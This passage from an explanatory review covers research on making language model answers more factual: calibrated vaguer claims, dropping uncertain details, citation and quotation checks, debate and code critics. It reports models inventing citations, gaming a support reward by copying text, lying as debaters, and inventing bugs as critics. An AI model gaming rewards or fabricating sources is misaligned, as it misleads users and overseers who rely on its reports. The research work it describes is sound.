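If the user accepts an error rate of 20%, the method gives the third version, the most specific one that meets the target. The error rate measured on the held-out questions has to be somewhat below 20%, because those questions might have been unusually easy.

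The held-out questions are essential because samples can agree on a wrong answer. A model can give the same wrong year 82 times, and the calibration step measures how often claims with that much agreement are false.

### What the guarantee covers

If ε is the acceptable error rate and α is the acceptable risk that calibration goes wrong, the guarantee is

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate on new questions at or below 20%. The guarantee holds even if vaguer versions of a claim aren't always more accurate, which matters because the vaguer versions GPT-4o writes don't always follow from the more specific ones.

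This guarantee holds only on average, so the chance that "the 1880s" is right for this bridge could be higher or lower than 80%. The method could be wrong about half of all obscure bridges and still meet the target if it did well enough on famous ones.

The new questions must also come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A threshold set on trivia may fail on medical questions, or on trivia about less famous people. Replacing the model would require recalibrating the threshold, because the new model's samples might agree more often when they are wrong.

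Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B on SimpleQA, using half the questions for calibration and half for testing. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer. It stayed within the guaranteed range and close to the lower limit, which is desirable because much higher accuracy would suggest that the claims were vaguer than necessary. The same held for 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, where the model was more accurate to begin with.

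Asking Llama to be less specific worked poorly. It often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence the researchers asked for.

The method made a small model more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. But this is weak evidence that the small model knows more, because it could give vaguer answers and the researchers had changed the grading instructions to accept them.

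They also used 3,770 examples of these rewrites to train Llama to adjust single claims without sampling 100 answers each time. The models made claims in biographies more accurate, although none of the training examples came from biographies. The models left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. One changed Miguel Díaz's birthdate from "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994" when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day that "is not a typical or common birthdate". This is vaguer without being clearly true, and the statistical guarantee doesn't cover it because nobody calibrated the models on biographies.

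### Removing the least certain details

*Factuality on Demand* also describes how to train a model to make longer answers more accurate by leaving things out. Mistral-7B first writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into separate claims. The researchers then ask Mistral whether each claim is true and use the probability it gives to "True" as its confidence. They remove the least certain claims one by one until Wikipedia supports a target share of those left, and GPT-4 joins these into a new biography.

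They repeated this for 500 people, with targets from 10% to 100%, and fine-tuned Mistral on the results. They then tested it on 183 other people. The shares of biographies that met three of the targets were:

| Required share of supported facts | No instruction about accuracy | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
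| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained only verified facts, compared with none of either baseline's.

The model also doesn't follow the targets very precisely. A user who wanted at least 90% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%. Asking for 90% succeeded 12.6% of the time, while asking for 100% met the 90% requirement at least 23.6% of the time, since a biography with only verified facts also meets it.

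The researchers also plotted the number of facts in each method's biographies against their accuracy. At around 90% accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained more facts than those the untrained model wrote with the same instruction. But the two curves were close, so the training improved the trade-off only modestly. The researchers tested only one fairly small model, writing biographies in English.

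Removing facts can waste partial knowledge. If the model has high confidence that Díaz was born in 1994 but low confidence in the day, deleting the whole date loses the year, while backing off to "born in 1994" would keep it.

### Are cautious answers still useful?

A true answer can be too vague to be useful. Jiang and colleagues instructed their grader to accept any true generalisation, so "Something" counts as consistent with "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" is an acceptable answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model could therefore reach almost perfect accuracy without any knowledge. The method avoids this only by choosing the most specific version that meets the target, and when the model has little knowledge, even that version may contain almost no information. For a question about where Pepi Litman was born, the method replaced "Kiev" with "a major cultural and historical center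 of Ukraine" at a stricter setting.

A model could instead stop making its answer less specific at some point and admit that it doesn't know. Ackerman and Goldsmith found that people do something similar when they can, because a very wide range sounds absurd. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't ask users which answers they found helpful, so their results don't show when a model should switch to saying it doesn't know.

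Some users would also rather have the exact guess. Someone searching a newspaper archive for the opening of the bridge could start with 1887 even if it has only a 30% chance of being right, because a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. An engraver making a plaque would want the decade, or no date at all. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident an answer has to be, so the model would usually have to infer the stakes from context.

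The model could satisfy both users by writing "probably 1887, and almost certainly the 1880s". Jiang and colleagues object that people interpret words like "probably" differently, and that a model that states 80% confidence may not be right 80% of the time. They therefore prefer a vaguer claim with no hedge. That avoids the ambiguity, but the person who could have used the guess doesn't get it.

This objection is stronger against rules that apply one level of caution to everyone than against methods that let the user choose, such as a stated confidence target. But training on immediate ratings may still penalize caution. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusing to answer lowered people's ratings far more than factual errors did.

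### When the model's confidence is misleading

All of these methods need a signal that separates what the model knows from what it is guessing, such as agreement between samples, the probability of "True", or the model's decision to abstain. If the signal is weak, calibration can still keep the average error rate down, but only by making all answers vaguer. For example, if a model repeats many false dates as consistently as true ones, the threshold has to rise for every question to meet the target error rate, and the model then gives vaguer answers even where it had the exact date right.

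A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the facts it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, then add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because Einstein is so strongly associated with relativity.

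Eight model configurations from four developers had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2% on 2,925 questions. Many errors remained even when the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the models were less confident when they made these mistakes. If they were, a confidence target could still prevent some of the errors. Otherwise, checking what the model knows one fact at a time would miss them, because they come from how the model combines the facts.

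## Does requiring a quotation or citation for each detail keep it true?

Developers can require a model to give a source for each detail instead of relying on its memory. A reader can then check whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether it supports the claim. Even a real source that is quoted accurately can fail to support the claim.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an answer from GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. GopherCite was asked on what day the pubs ran dry in "9-3", a poem about a rugby match. It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted four lines from a real page of the lyrics. The lines mention the pubs but contain no date, and 17 March 1977 was a Thursday.

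### Does the source exist?

Asking for citations without checking them can make invented citations more common. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compared prompts on nine fine-tuned open models. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers containing an invented one rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The size of the increase is uncertain because the study's original checking procedure gave a smaller one, from 32% to 57%.

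A reward for citations may not have caused the habit, since a model that merely follows instructions would also try to supply citations it doesn't have. Most of the increase over the base models appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. That fits earlier evidence that models learn to invent details by imitating answers that contain facts they haven't learned.

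Invented references remain common in newer models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some invented references also get past human reviewers. One conference paper listed in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) cites a preprint whose number is a row of Xs.

Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems with web access. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. By this measure, each system invented 3% to 13% of its links, although the count would also include dead links to real pages that the archive never saved.

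Checking whether a link works is easy to automate. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because a separate count found that 0.4% to 1.8% of links were probably invented even after correction. The tool also couldn't classify many links, mostly because websites blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged.

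Developers can also prevent invented sources by restricting a model to papers it has retrieved from a scholarly index. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model this way to find the paper that a passage should cite. The model can still choose the wrong paper. It is rewarded for choosing the one that the passage's author cited, which is a reasonable proxy for whether the paper supports the passage but not a direct test.

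### Exact quotations in GopherCite

GopherCite enforces the second check automatically. It sends the question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. As GopherCite writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so it can't invent a quotation, though it can still choose an irrelevant one.

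People judged the third check. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers, then used it for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of many samples. The shares of answers that were both plausible and supported were:

| Version | Short factual questions | Questions asking for explanations |
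|---|---|---|
| Prompted with a few examples, exact quotations enforced | – | 20.7% |
| Fine-tuned on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| The same, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| The same, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Exact quotation guarantees little. In the first row, every quotation was real, yet about four in five answers failed. Some failed because the answer was implausible, so the failure rate doesn't only measure whether the quotations supported the answers. Most of the later improvement came from training and selection based on human judgements of whole answers.

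GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its short factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations passed. These results are from 2022 and cover about 120 questions of each kind, so they are better evidence for the design than for what current models can do.

### Verified quotations in a debate

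A real quotation can still support the wrong conclusion if nobody presents the rest of the evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether having an opponent argue the other side helps. A judge who could not see the short story in question had to choose between two answers to a question about it. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers. In the comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

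In both conditions, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Their accuracy was:

| Who argued | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The single adviser's quotations went through the same check as the debaters', but the model judge did little better than guessing. This suggests that an opponent who can quote the other side adds a good deal to verification. When human judges with a single adviser made mistakes, it was most often because they hadn't got a dishonest adviser to reveal the key quotations.

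Khan and colleagues also found that selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The courtroom prosecutor in the earlier experiments, like the single adviser, faced no opponent.

In the debates, model judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate when debaters could only quote. However, some believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Debaters also sometimes chose quotations badly, which was the most common reason human judges got debates wrong.

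### Training on whether the source supports the claim

Newer systems automate the third check and include it in the reward. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes one that rewards the model for correct answers, for citations that a classifier labels as supportive, and for declining when the documents don't contain the answer.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using a reward that included citation quality. The model's score on a test of scientific literature questions rose from 72.3 to 88.3 during reinforcement learning. That score measures more than citation quality, so it doesn't show how many unsupported citations the training removed. They also let a language model add new grading criteria during training, partly to penalise answers that copied retrieved text to make their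 citations look more precise.

A citation check can also miss an invented detail if it accepts partial support. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) can rate a statement as fully supported when the source supports "most" of its information. Suppose a model writes that a stone bridge with four arches crosses a certain river and opened in 1887, and the source confirms everything except the year, which the model invented. The judge could still give the sentence full marks. Scoring the year as a separate claim would avoid this.

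Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how a support reward can encourage copying. If the source supports a share s_c of copied sentences and s_a of sentences the model writes itself, and ρ is the share of sentences that it copies, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a).

Suppose the source supports 95% of the sentences a model copies from it and 80% of the sentences the model writes itself. If the reward is the share of sentences the source supports, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

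Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the results were:

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Average words | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward, penalty for departing from the starting model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
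| Support reward, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The support reward almost eliminated unsupported sentences, but the answers became much less useful. The copying penalty made the model decline most questions instead.

Their solution gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it, and it adds information that isn't in the question. For example, "The song was released" gets no credit in an answer about when a song came out. The method also compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for that question, so an uninformative sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer.

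Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported by a median of 38% and raised the number that were supported by a median of 46%. Two model judges rated the answers about as highly as those from before training. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding support can reduce unsupported detail without just shortening answers, but the passages themselves could still be wrong.

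### Critics that quote real code and invent faults

A model that reviews computer code always has the code available to quote. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to quote pieces of a program and explain what was wrong with each. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, then ranked critiques of those programs. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

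One program was supposed to open files only from a certain folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged the program's check on file location as insecure. It also quoted the line that opens the file for reading, with a warning that this could "create unintended vulnerabilities". Both quotations were accurate, but McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other criticisms. In other cases, the alleged bug didn't exist. A quotation shows which line a criticism refers to, but a reader still has to check what the code does to know whether the criticism is right.

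This kind of training doesn't necessarily increase fabrication. CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than ChatGPT prompted to do the same job. The contractors knew about at least one real bug in most of the programs and were told to favour accurate critiques, so they were better placed to catch errors than someone rating an unfamiliar answer.

Reinforcement learning also made the critic more cautious, so it sometimes missed problems. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure to make its critiques more complete:

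1. The software makes the critic quote some code and comment on it, and samples four versions.
2. The reward model picks the best two, and the critic extends each with another quotation and comment, again in four versions.
3. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the software chooses the one with the highest value of (reward model score) + k × (number of quoted passages).

k sets how much each complaint adds to a critique's score. Suppose a critique with two complaints scores 1.0 before this bonus and one with five complaints scores 0.4. At k = 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. At k = 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6, even if it scored lower before the bonus because it invented a bug. The bonus for including the bridge's opening year works the same way, but developers can adjust k without retraining the model.

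Larger values of k produced critiques that missed fewer serious problems but included more imaginary or trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training other models. At a middle setting, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, partly because they deleted some of its comments.

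Invented faults have since become a practical problem for software maintainers. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project stopped paying rewards for security bug reports after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. It also describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to look for reasons to reject a finding, all endorsed a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test on the software showed that the flaw didn't exist.

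Model reviewers can also reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often judged that correct programs didn't meet the requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. *ConceptRM* (2026) points out that disproving such complaints takes experienced developers considerable effort.

One response is to check whether each review comment fits the code it is about, as *HalluJudge* (2026) does. On projects at the software company Atlassian, it reached an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 0.85, at an average cost of about $0.009. When a comment predicts that a program will fail, running the program is probably a better check than asking another model.

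### When a real source misleads

GopherCite's reward model was given the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not have detected a next sentence that reversed the meaning. Checking the whole page would catch this, but it would not reveal that later researchers had failed to replicate the quoted study. Menick and colleagues suggest adding an opponent that searches for contrary evidence, as the debaters did. That works only if the opponent can find the evidence and chooses it well.

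An accurate quotation can also mislead readers when the answer changes how they interpret it. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported, although it is literally false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original model, which did not provide quotations, gave truthful and informative answers 21.2% of the time, so learning to quote made almost no difference on that measure.

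Sources can also be wrong. GopherCite used whatever pages Google Search returned, including unreliable ones. Restricting it to a list of approved sources would help with some questions, but even good reference works contain errors, and no list would cover every subject.

Some true claims have no source to quote. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model might have to list every president's occupations. A claim about how many Wikipedia articles contain a certain word requires counting the articles. Few people have written that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, so a model that must quote a source can more easily support the slogan that it does. Menick and colleagues suggest also letting models argue from common sense, but a judge would then have to assess the argument without a source to compare it with.
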